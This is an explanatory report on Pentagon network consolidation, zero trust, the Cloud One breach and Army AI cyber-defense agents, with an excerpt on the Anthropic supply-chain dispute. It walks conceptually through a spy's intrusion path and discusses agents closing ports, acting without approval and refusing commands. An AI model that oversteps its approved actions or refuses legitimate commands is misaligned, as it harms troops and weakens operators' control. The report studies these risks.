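To move an agency, the contractor finds out what is connected to the old network, sets up or replaces each computer to match the standard configuration, and transfers and trains the users. Someone then has to switch off the old network, and until that happens the department has to maintain both.

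DISA moved its own staff to DoDNet early. *DISA is transforming connectivity* (Buechel and Walden, 2023) reports that the agency transferred more than 10,000 users in six weeks in 2023 and shut down their old network. Progress then slowed. DoDNet had just over 30,000 users in July 2024, according to Leidos (2024), and Stanton told the Senate in March 2026 that more than 40,000 users and 300 sites had moved. Leidos still gave the number of users as "more than 40,000" in August.

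DISA's original solicitation required the contractor to move at least 370,000 users, according to DefenseScoop's *DISA seeks industry input on CommandNet migration following GAO protest* (2026). About 11 percent of that number had moved after four years. In 2024, Leidos announced a smaller goal of more than 160,000 users within five years, and DISA had moved about a quarter of that number.

*CommandNet* would extend the same approach to the 11 combatant commands, each of which runs its own network. It covers about 231,000 users at 200 sites. Davies's order to the commands, which DefenseScoop dates to May 2026, set a deadline of the end of fiscal 2028. She called the consolidation "essential to advancing enterprise modernization" (Harper, 2026, *DISA issues additional notice to industry for massive migration of combatant commands*). Stanton gave another reason in his March testimony. He wanted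 the commands' best communications specialists to plan operations instead of doing routine system management.

The commands may be harder to move than the agencies because their networks connect commanders with troops, weapons and allies. General Dynamics Information Technology, a competitor of Leidos, made a similar point in July 2026 when it protested DISA's plan to give Leidos the work without competition. DISA had argued that no other company could start in time to meet the deadline. It withdrew the plan and asked companies for information, first in July and again on 27 August, when it gave them one day to reply. Washington Technology's *DISA sends mixed signals on combatant command network migration* (2026) judged that DISA might be preparing either a real competition or a better justification for choosing Leidos. Federal News Network's *DISA once again seeks to expand Leidos’ Enclave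 contract* (2026) reported that by 1 October DISA had again concluded that only Leidos could do the job.

The schedule is very tight. If the moves had started on 1 December 2026, DISA would have had to move about 10,500 users a month for 22 months to finish on time. It moved its own staff at roughly 7,000 a month, but only for six weeks. Between July 2024 and March 2026, DoDNet grew by about 500 users a month.

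*Mission Network as a Service* is for the secret-level networks that commanders use to run operations. A commander who needs a network for a mission would assemble it from standard parts on one shared secret network, instead of spending months building it. Katie Arrington, acting chief information officer before Davies, said in late 2025 that the service would merge roughly 17 networks and be running in under a year, according to MeriTalk. That puts her deadline at about the end of 2026. Stanton expected a related network for working with allies to be ready by January 2027.

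### One baseline, one shared flaw

All of these projects depend on a common *baseline*, meaning that every site uses the same approved equipment, software and settings. Suppose Microsoft releases an urgent patch and one expert team needs three days to test it on each configuration. With a shared baseline, all 11 commands can install the patch after three days, but if each has its own configuration, the last command waits 33 days. Testing all 11 configurations at the same time would also take three days, but the department would need 11 expert teams.

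A baseline also makes it safer to automate repairs. In November 2026 Stanton asked an audience to imagine automating a configuration change on their existing networks. If 11 networks are built differently, a change that works on ten might disconnect troops on the eleventh. Stanton said the department could not automate such changes until it made its networks less complex, Harper reported.

The drawback is that a flaw in the baseline affects everyone who uses it. Suppose each of 11 separate networks has an independent 5 percent chance of being breached each year. The chance that at least one is breached in a given year is 43 percent, but the chance that all of them are is almost zero. If a single network with the same 5 percent chance replaces them, breaches become much rarer but each one affects all 11 commands, so the average number of commands affected per year stays the same.

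Merging the networks therefore reduces the average loss only if the new network is better protected than the old ones. If faster patching cut the chance of a break-in to 2 percent, the average loss would fall by 60 percent. But losing everything at once would still be far more likely than with separate networks.

Separate networks are less safe than they look in the example, because many of them already run the same commercial products. A flaw in Windows could affect several military commands at once even without a merger. The owner of a merged network can divide it into sections to limit how far an intruder gets, which is one purpose of zero trust.

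### An intrusion, step by step

Thunderdome, DISA's zero-trust system, combines a tool that verifies users' identities, a gateway for reaching applications, and network equipment that administrators can reconfigure from one place. It checks the user, device, location and time before granting access, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. Officials planned to extend it across DoDNet, starting with Southern Command and the Coast Guard, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DISA, Navy Progress in Zero Trust Implementation Goals*.

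Suppose the supply depot has moved to DoDNet, and a spy who wants to know which spare parts an Army division has ordered tricks a clerk into revealing a password. If the spy tries to log in from a computer abroad, Thunderdome should block the login because the department does not manage that computer and the location is wrong. An old network that required only a password would let the spy in.

The spy then sends the clerk a document that uses a flaw in the laptop's software to install a hidden program. The spy's requests now come from the clerk's account, on an approved laptop, at the depot, during working hours. A zero-trust system can block a laptop that lacks a required patch, but a zero-day flaw has no patch yet. Unless other security software detects the hidden program, Thunderdome will probably treat the spy as the clerk.

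Next, the spy looks for other machines to attack and tries the payroll server. The clerk has no reason to use it, so Thunderdome should block the connection. Zero trust helps most at this step, because many exploit chains require an intruder to get from one machine to another. Randy Resnick, director of the Pentagon's zero-trust office, said the aim was that adversaries "can't move laterally, they can't break out of a micro segment", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside the Pentagon’s 2025 Cyber, Tech, Acquisition Reforms*. A micro segment is a very small section of a network with its own controls.

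But the clerk needs the ordering program for work, so the spy can use it too and read the division's orders without exploiting anything else. Thunderdome controls who can reach the program but doesn't repair it, so if the program has an old flaw, the spy may also be able to take over the server it runs on. From there the spy could use any connection the server is allowed to make, perhaps to a database of orders from every depot.

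Thunderdome also records these requests. A clerk who suddenly downloads 10,000 orders should stand out, and defenders can then cut off the account, but if nobody is watching, a spy can take the data. DOT&E observed in fiscal 2022 that even partial zero trust could help commands continue their missions during an attack if well-trained, experienced defenders supported it.

The spy would gain much more by taking over the system that administrators use to set the rules. DISA advertises that administrators can apply security policies to all the relevant equipment "at the push of a button". This helps them close a dangerous route quickly, but an intruder with the same access could open routes just as quickly.

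### The Cloud One breach

Intruders have reportedly gained this kind of access to another shared military system. On 27 November 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud computing platform. One of its anonymous sources said the hackers had used a software flaw to reach the control plane, which the source compared to a universal remote (The Straits Times, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, 2026).

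Cloud One runs scores of applications, including one that combines air defense radar data from across North America and one that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations. The source said the intruders could in theory have checked the status of aircraft or followed the movement of spare parts. Reuters could not establish who the intruders were, which flaw they used or whether they took any data. The Air Force declined to discuss the security of specific systems.

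The response also halted updates to applications already running on Cloud One, so Air Force staff could not install fixes just as technology companies were disclosing a new batch of serious flaws. If the applications had run on separate systems, the other owners could have continued patching. The Air Force also paused moving more applications to Cloud One.

Cloud One is not part of DoDNet, and Reuters gave no evidence that the hackers had used AI. The breach still shows that moving to a modern shared platform does not remove the danger Stanton described. But it also gives some support to his argument for prompt upgrades, because two of the sources said the intrusion was discovered during a system upgrade.

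### The evidence for Thunderdome

In April 2025 Resnick announced that Thunderdome had achieved all 152 of the department's zero-trust outcomes, according to DefenseScoop's *DISA’s Thunderdome achieves advanced zero-trust goals*. A team from the chief information officer's office confirmed the result. Only the Navy's Flank Speed, a cloud version of Microsoft's office software, had achieved all 152 earlier.

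This is good evidence that Thunderdome has the required features, but weaker evidence that ordinary operators can use them to stop an attack. According to AFCEA, DISA reported faster connections and better security in an earlier trial with about 1,500 users at three locations, though the agency was evaluating its own product.

The Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, had much less evidence. In fiscal 2024 it recorded only an early cyber assessment of Thunderdome on the unclassified network. DOT&E's *Digital Modernization Strategy (DMS)* says that nobody ran operationally realistic tests of the department's network modernization projects that year, apart from one assessment of a secret-level office system. DOT&E therefore could not judge whether the projects worked or would survive an attack. DISA planned to fund operationally realistic tests of Thunderdome in fiscal 2025.

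The regional security stacks had also gone into service before testers had shown that they worked, and their operators lacked training. Stanton seemed aware of the training problem in November, when he said it was "a dream" to give a combatant command a complex zero-trust system and expect its staff to operate it properly without training. He said DISA was developing the training alongside the system.

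### The September 2027 deadline

Every part of the department has to achieve 91 of the 152 outcomes, called the "target level", on its unclassified and secret IT systems by 30 September 2027. The other 61 make up the "advanced level", which is due in fiscal 2032, according to slides from the chief information officer's office (DoW CIO, 2025).

As of February 2025, the department's 58 components had completed 14 percent of the target-level zero-trust activities, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*. Marine Corps Col. Gary Kipe, chief of staff of the zero-trust office, said then that the department was "not anywhere close to being done". Officials do not appear to have published a newer department-wide figure.

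The department had published its zero-trust strategy a little over two years earlier and had 31 months left. To finish on time, it would have to work about five times as fast as before. That was possible because organizations often spend the first years of a project on planning and buying equipment, then finish many activities close together. But when about two years remained, Resnick said the components would "need every bit of those 24 months", according to Defense One (2025). They still had to wait for equipment, write policies and move users and data.

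Some organizations were also unsure when the work would count as finished. The Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive* listed "undefined criteria for completion" and slow decisions among the obstacles.

Stanton was more confident about the Fourth Estate agencies. In March 2026 he said DISA was "on a clear path" to meet the deadline for 11 of them. But DISA planned to deliver Thunderdome by moving the agencies to DoDNet, and the published figures do not show those moves speeding up.

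In November 2026, less than 11 months before the deadline, DISA was still looking for a company to build a prototype of a new identity system for the whole department. DISA called the system "the critical first layer" of the zero-trust design (Mitchell, 2026, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*). The department already had six approved identity systems, but a prototype started that late would probably not be in general use by the deadline.

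The department also plans to retire the last regional security stacks by the end of fiscal 2027, more than a year later than it planned in 2021. If zero trust is late, the department may have to keep maintaining the old equipment.

Civilian agencies are having trouble too. GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance as They Refine Zero Trust* (2026) found that only 5 of 22 agencies had fully addressed the selected federal guidance in their plans. Bernstein's *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (2026) reports that, after the Cloud One breach, experts described zero trust as a moving target rather than an end state. The Pentagon could meet its deadline and still have to change the controls as attackers adapt.

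### Readiness rules and approvals

New networks will also deteriorate unless people maintain them, so Stanton asked in September for prompt upgrades and periodic requalification. As far as the published accounts show, he did not announce a deadline for upgrades or a penalty for missing one.

Some of the means to enforce such rules already exist. The commander of each area of the DODIN and the cybersecurity providers who monitor it report through the military's readiness system, according to DCDC. In March Stanton said he was writing policies to set common reporting standards and make particular people responsible for defensive work. He also said DISA and his command were raising training standards for the providers. If the reports also had to list unsupported software and overdue patches, a commander could not easily get a good rating for a neglected network.

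Prompt upgrades also carry risk. In November 2026, a classified communications network at the National Security Agency went down. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say* that there were no immediate signs of a cyberattack and that the outage may have been linked to a series of software upgrades. Even if the upgrades did not cause the outage, commanders who fear such failures have a reason to postpone their own upgrades.

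The department is also trying to make permission easier to obtain. On 24 September 2025 it announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, a five-phase process meant to provide "real-time cyber defense", according to the DoD CIO news page. In March 2026, Davies was still calling the existing framework broken. She wrote that month that she was reviewing who was responsible for what, and wanted standards that would reduce risk "rather than paperwork creation".

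A common baseline could also save the depot time. If officials have already approved DoDNet, the depot should be able to reuse that approval and document only its own ordering program. But the officials who authorize the depot's systems would have to accept the earlier tests, and Davies said such acceptance was proving very difficult to get.

### Money and orders since the warning

DISA had already committed itself to large contracts before Stanton spoke:

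| Date | Company and work | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Leidos, moving agencies to DoDNet | Up to $11.5 billion |
| 2023 | Booz Allen Hamilton, Thunderdome | Up to $1.86 billion |
| July 2024 | Leidos, running DoDNet | $823 million |
| November 2025 | Hewlett Packard Enterprise, modernizing data centers | $931 million |
| August 2026 | Peraton, communications infrastructure | $953 million |

Adding these amounts would count the $823 million order twice, because it falls under the $11.5 billion contract. Several are also limits on what DISA may spend over many years, not money it has spent. *DISA awards Peraton $953M communications infrastructure contract* (Wilkers, 2026) reported the Peraton award on 18 August, only three weeks before the speech, but the award renewed an existing program and cannot have been a response to the speech.

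The fiscal 2027 budget request cannot have been a response to the warning either, because that fiscal year began on 1 October 2026 and the White House sends its request to Congress months in advance. The annual defense bill was still pending in early December, so Congress could still add something to it. However, a defense authorization act mostly sets policy and spending limits, so the department would need a separate appropriation to pay for repairs. The fiscal 2028 request is the first full budget request that the warning could have shaped.

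DISA took at least two relevant steps after the speech, choosing Leidos for CommandNet again in October and starting to look for an identity prototype in November. Both continued work already under way before September. None of the published contracts, orders or budget documents described here can be traced to the warning, but Stanton may have influenced decisions in private, and three months is a short time in Pentagon budgeting.

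The savings from standardization may not go toward upkeep. When DISA announced the 2022 Leidos contract, it said the department needed cost savings "to fund warfighting systems and other department priorities". If the department takes the savings out of the network budget, DISA could finish the new networks and then lack the money to maintain them.

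## AI agents as network defenders

DISA's standard networks are probably years from completion, but the Army already uses AI agents on its existing networks. Its leaders argue that people cannot respond fast enough to attacks run by AI. In August 2026 Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, an Army deputy chief of staff, said that adversaries operated "at machine speed" while the Army defended its network at human speed, according to TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions*. Thomas Hensley, who commands the Sixteenth Air Force, said the same month that AI had cut work that once took months or years to "minutes and seconds", according to Air Combat Command. That may be true of single steps, but in published tests the models usually needed hours to write an exploit or take over a practice network.

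Stanton agrees that the Pentagon needs agents. The dispute is over how much an agent may do before a person approves it.

### Project Griffin

On 27 April 2026 the Army invited executives from 14 technology companies to the Pentagon for a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imaginary crisis. The companies included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the U.S. Army. In the scenario, an enemy launched thousands of autonomous cyberattacks at once.

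AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* reports that Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, drew about 20 possible capabilities from the exercise and narrowed them to three projects. One would let Panoptic Junction, an existing tool for spotting threats, act on what it finds. Another would use agents to assess the security of the Army's network and its suppliers. The third, Project Griffin, would build agents that respond to attacks.

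In August the Army asked industry for Griffin's main system, the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON). IRON would take in data from the Army's network sensors, distinguish attacks from false alarms, and respond through security products such as Microsoft Defender. For now, it would be able to take seven kinds of action, from placing a temporary firewall block to patching a vulnerability, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026). If it could install patches reliably, it would also help with the deferred maintenance Stanton complained about.

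The Army wanted administrators to be able to set how confident IRON must be before it takes each level of action. At the supply depot, for example, they might let IRON block one laptop when it is 60 percent sure of an infection but require 95 percent before it disconnects a server. IRON would also have to record everything it does. A "master kill switch" would stop pending actions at the higher levels within seconds, and an "undo" function would reverse commands already carried out, though restoring a blocked connection wouldn't make up for an urgent message that arrived late.

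Cost was another concern. AI companies usually charge by the *token*, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and network sensors produce a lot of data. If an agent read 10 billion tokens a day at $1 per million, the bill would be $10,000 a day, or more than $3.6 million a year. Wayne Sok, who manages defensive cyber products for the Army, warned companies not to offer an attractive pilot and then present an inflated bill.

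Sok also asked for help deploying agents without creating new vulnerabilities. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," he said. An agent that can change security settings across a network is a valuable target, like the control system that hackers reportedly reached in the Cloud One breach. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Sutton (2026) warned that attackers could compromise a model at any point from training data to deployment.

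The Army received more than 100 submissions and narrowed the field to ten companies, then two. In late October it named Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, a technology contractor, for a pilot worth a total of $2.6 million (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). The pilot is far smaller than DISA's network contracts, and the Army does not appear to have published any results.

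### Task Force Lexington

Army Cyber Command was already building its own agents. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people who work only on AI. They give each agent a job that a person in the cyber force would normally do, such as data engineer or host analyst (someone who looks for signs of intrusion on individual computers).

Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, head of Army Cyber Command, said the agents train to the same standard as people. According to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026), each agent has a "job qualification record" and then goes on a mission while a person watches. An agent that makes a mistake gets more training. This is a sensible way to find errors, but a qualification may be less reassuring for an agent than for a person, because a model can do well on a test and then fail at a slightly different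 task in a way no trained analyst would.

By August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" searching the DODIN every day, as well as agents that simulate attackers, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026). Eubank said the task force had "purposely" avoided the leading commercial models, partly because of the price of tokens. Avoiding them also makes the task force less dependent on any one company, but its agents may be less capable than an attacker's.

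In October Eubank said the task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. Human Cyber Protection Teams hunt for intruders and help network owners defend their networks. The agents practice in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before working in the Army's part of the DODIN. The task force was also sharing its tools with Stanton's command, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026).

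Eubank said an agent did in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months, Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*. Ceder does not identify the task, or say whether the officer was working on it full-time or how anyone checked the agent's answer. It would be more useful to know how many real intrusions the agents have found and how many false alarms they have raised, but the Army does not appear to have released those figures.

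Eubank also said in October that none of the agents had "strayed". But people were still supervising all their work and the agents had permission to do very little, so their record is weak evidence of how they would behave with more freedom.

The command intends to let AI agents do more work unsupervised. A governance board decides which tasks they may do this way, and Eubank wants to reduce the restrictions gradually. After the April exercise, he said AI was "not just about augmenting the human" and that if it were, the Army would be further behind than it believed, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026).

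### Staff, training and software rules

The Pentagon does not have enough people to defend its networks by hand. Mark Gorak, an official in the chief information officer's office, said in November that the Pentagon's cyber workforce of about 240,000 was 24,000 people short, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*.

Kirsten Davies, then the chief information officer, put technology ahead of hiring. Graham quoted her in September as saying, "We have to throw technology at the cyber problem." Her approach makes sense because filling every vacancy would enlarge the workforce by only about a tenth, while Microsoft's monthly fixes had risen about tenfold. But agents save little labor if a person has to approve everything they do.

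In a June keynote, Davies said that the military's transformation also had to include the next generation of cyber specialists, according to AFCEA's *Developing the Next Generation of Cyber Talent Is a Priority* (2026).

In November Gorak announced that AI would become a "fundamental requirement" in training for all 79 of the department's defined cybersecurity roles. He also wants to test job candidates on a practice network, with a strict time limit and AI to help them. That would show whether candidates can complete a task with AI, but perhaps not whether they would notice when the AI was wrong.

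Davies had also signed new software rules, which took effect on 8 September, two days before Stanton spoke. They encourage using AI to write and modernize programs but treat the code it produces as "unverified input". Developers must review and test that code as thoroughly as if a person had written it, and they remain fully accountable for it. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that a person must approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical to security or safety.

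Developers must also record which models and versions they used. If someone later discovers that a model tends to make a particular mistake, the department can look for the programs that may contain it. The rules also forbid staff from entering nonpublic code or configuration scripts into AI tools the department has not approved, since those files could show an attacker how a network works.

As Harper describes them, the rules cover software development. They do not seem to establish when an agent may change a setting on a network that troops are using.

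### Stanton's conditions

Stanton's objection in September was about that kind of change. He asked whether the people in charge of an agent could code and whether they understood "sequence, selection and iteration", ports, and protocols. Sequence, selection and iteration are the basic elements of a program, which mean doing steps in order, choosing between steps, and repeating them. Ports are numbered channels that separate different kinds of network traffic, and protocols are the rules computers follow to exchange data. Lawrence reported Stanton as saying that an agent would not be unleashed on his network "if you don't know what the agent's doing."

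His example was an infantryman who is "in contact", meaning in a firefight, and has a software-defined radio. Software controls how such a radio works, so the radio can connect to a network in many ways. If the soldier's unit moves and its radios begin sending data through a port the network rarely uses, an agent might mistake the unfamiliar traffic for an intrusion and close the port. The radios would then be unable to reach headquarters, and the soldier could not call for artillery.

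The agent in this example has followed a reasonable rule without information about the battle, and has not malfunctioned or escaped anyone's control. A person could make the same mistake, but an agent could repeat it on hundreds of devices before anyone noticed. Stanton said he could not accept the risk of an agent "severing communications while we've got troops in contact" through a change he did not understand.

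He therefore wanted operators to work out the consequences of using an agent, including what he called third-order impacts, before deploying it. In the example, the first effect is a closed port, the second is a lost radio link, and the third is a unit without artillery support. An operator who looked only at the first effect would think the agent had done well.

Stanton suggested that *digital twins*, simulated copies of a network, could help predict such effects. An operator would let the agent close the port in the copy, check whether every important connection still worked, and only then allow the change on the real network. Stanton's staff already map the paths that military missions depend on, so the operator would know which connections to check.

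A digital twin of a network is only as accurate as the information used to build it. If a technician set up a server by hand years ago and left no record, the twin may omit it, and a change that passes a test on the twin could still cut off a unit. The Pentagon lacks a complete list of its systems, so twins will probably work better for its new standard networks than for its neglected ones. Operators would also have to update the twin whenever troops moved.

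Despite these concerns, Stanton supports using AI agents for defense. According to Harper, he said in November that the department had to conduct its defense "agentically" or it would fall behind attackers who use AI. But he added that "we have to have the visibility to align with the control", and he thinks networks must be standardized before changes can be automated safely. Eubank's practice of having a person watch each agent meets some of Stanton's conditions. The two could disagree later if Army Cyber Command lets agents act alone before Stanton thinks the networks are ready. Stanton's command is also responsible for defending the Army's part of the DODIN.

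### The cost of waiting for a person

Requiring human approval is practical when attacks are few. The cloud attack attributed to ShinyHunters took about three hours, so an analyst who needed ten minutes to approve a response would have had time to stop it.

A flood of attacks like the one in the Army's exercise would be much harder to handle. If an analyst needs five minutes to check each alert, a team of 25 can check 300 an hour. If the agents raised 3,000 alerts in an hour, the last would wait about ten hours, and an intruder could finish the attack before anyone checked it.

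Letting the agents act alone would remove the wait, but many of their alerts could be false. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 events on a network is part of an attack, and that an agent flags 99 percent of the attacks and 1 percent of the harmless events. Out of 100,000 events, it would flag 99 of the 100 attacks and 999 harmless events, so only about 9 percent of its alerts would be real.

Whether 9 percent is enough to justify a block depends on what the block would interrupt. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *D* the harm an intruder would do while the agent waited for approval, and *B* the harm of a needless block. Blocking immediately is better on average when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *B* / (*B* + *D*).

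Suppose an intruder would do 20 units of harm while the agent waits. Needlessly blocking a payroll server does 1 unit of harm, so the agent should block it if the alert has more than a 5 percent chance of being real. Needlessly cutting a radio link in a firefight might do 1,000 units, so the agent should wait unless that chance is more than 98 percent. An alert with a 9 percent chance of being real therefore justifies immediately blocking the payroll server but not cutting the radio link.

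Griffin's adjustable thresholds could work this way, provided administrators know which systems troops depend on. Estimating the numbers for a real network is also much harder than inventing them for an example.

Pugh has suggested that the Army might need a different threshold in wartime, when a wave of attacks could make human oversight too slow, according to Developments Today's *The Army is testing how far autonomous cyber defense should go*. But a mistaken block also does more harm in wartime, when troops are in firefights. If the harm from mistaken blocks and the harm from intrusions both rose tenfold, the threshold would stay the same. The better argument for giving agents more freedom in wartime is that a flood of alerts makes each one wait longer for human review, which gives intruders more time to do damage.

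Agents could therefore begin with actions that are easy to reverse, on systems that troops in combat do not need. Sutton took a similar position in April, telling the House committee that AI would allow the department to automate cyber work in "lower risk areas". Blocking a suspicious laptop at the supply depot would probably qualify. If agents handled the laptops, people would have more time to consider actions that do not qualify, such as reconfiguring the link to an infantry unit.

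### The dispute with Anthropic

While the Army was developing its agents, the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's Claude, one of the strongest families of AI models, from its systems. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to require that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

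Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept, but Amodei refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March Davies ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September.

The Pentagon held that elected and appointed officials, not suppliers, should decide how the military uses what it buys. Hegseth pointed out that Raytheon does not dictate how the armed forces use its missiles. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, also worried that Anthropic could alter Claude's restrictions or the model itself. He said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes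 these reasons from the court's opinion.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for the two purposes the company had prohibited. It said it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" and suggested that the episode with the contractor had been a misunderstanding. It challenged the decision in two courts because the department had used two different laws.

On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside one designation, finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law covers a supplier's power to change how a product works, whatever its motive. Judge Karen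 Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop sabotage and deception, and that the law should not reach a company that openly enforces limits on its product.

The department had difficulty removing Claude. At the March hearing, Davies confirmed that its use was still "active", and Senator Jack Reed asked whether it was odd to keep using something the department had declared a risk. She answered that the department had allowed time and exceptions to avoid interfering with military operations, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript.

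In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September or risk losing their Pentagon business, but in August it told them to "stand by" because the outcome of the lawsuits might change its guidance again. According to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, a Pentagon official called the reprieve temporary and said the department-wide ban was absolute. Curi (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that another senior official reaffirmed the ban on 3 September despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

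The removal order hurt network defense mainly by restricting access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced a month after the order. Senior officials at the National Security Agency argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without the model. The department let the agency use it on an "experimental" basis to test military defenses and look for weaknesses in foreign networks, but the order probably still kept it from many people who maintain the Pentagon's networks.

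The Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic's models. One official said the department had adopted a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Cyber Command was building systems that could switch between models from any supplier or country, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Task Force Lexington was avoiding the leading commercial models anyway. By December OpenAI's newest models could take over a hardened practice network, so losing Anthropic's probably mattered less than it had in April.

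Any company can change its model's behavior in a new version, so switching suppliers does not remove the problem Michael raised. A defensive agent that refused a command during an attack could do as much harm as one that closed the wrong port. Operators would have to test each new version to meet Stanton's condition that they know what the agent is doing.

The South Korean news site iNews24 (2026), citing the BBC, reported in *Pentagon-Anthropic Conflict: 'Claude' Removed* that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products by 5 October, more than a month later than planned. iNews24 did not mention the National Security Agency's experiments with Mythos. Anthropic said after the September ruling that it was considering further review. No settlement or later ruling had been reported by early December, so the designation that was upheld in Washington remained in force.
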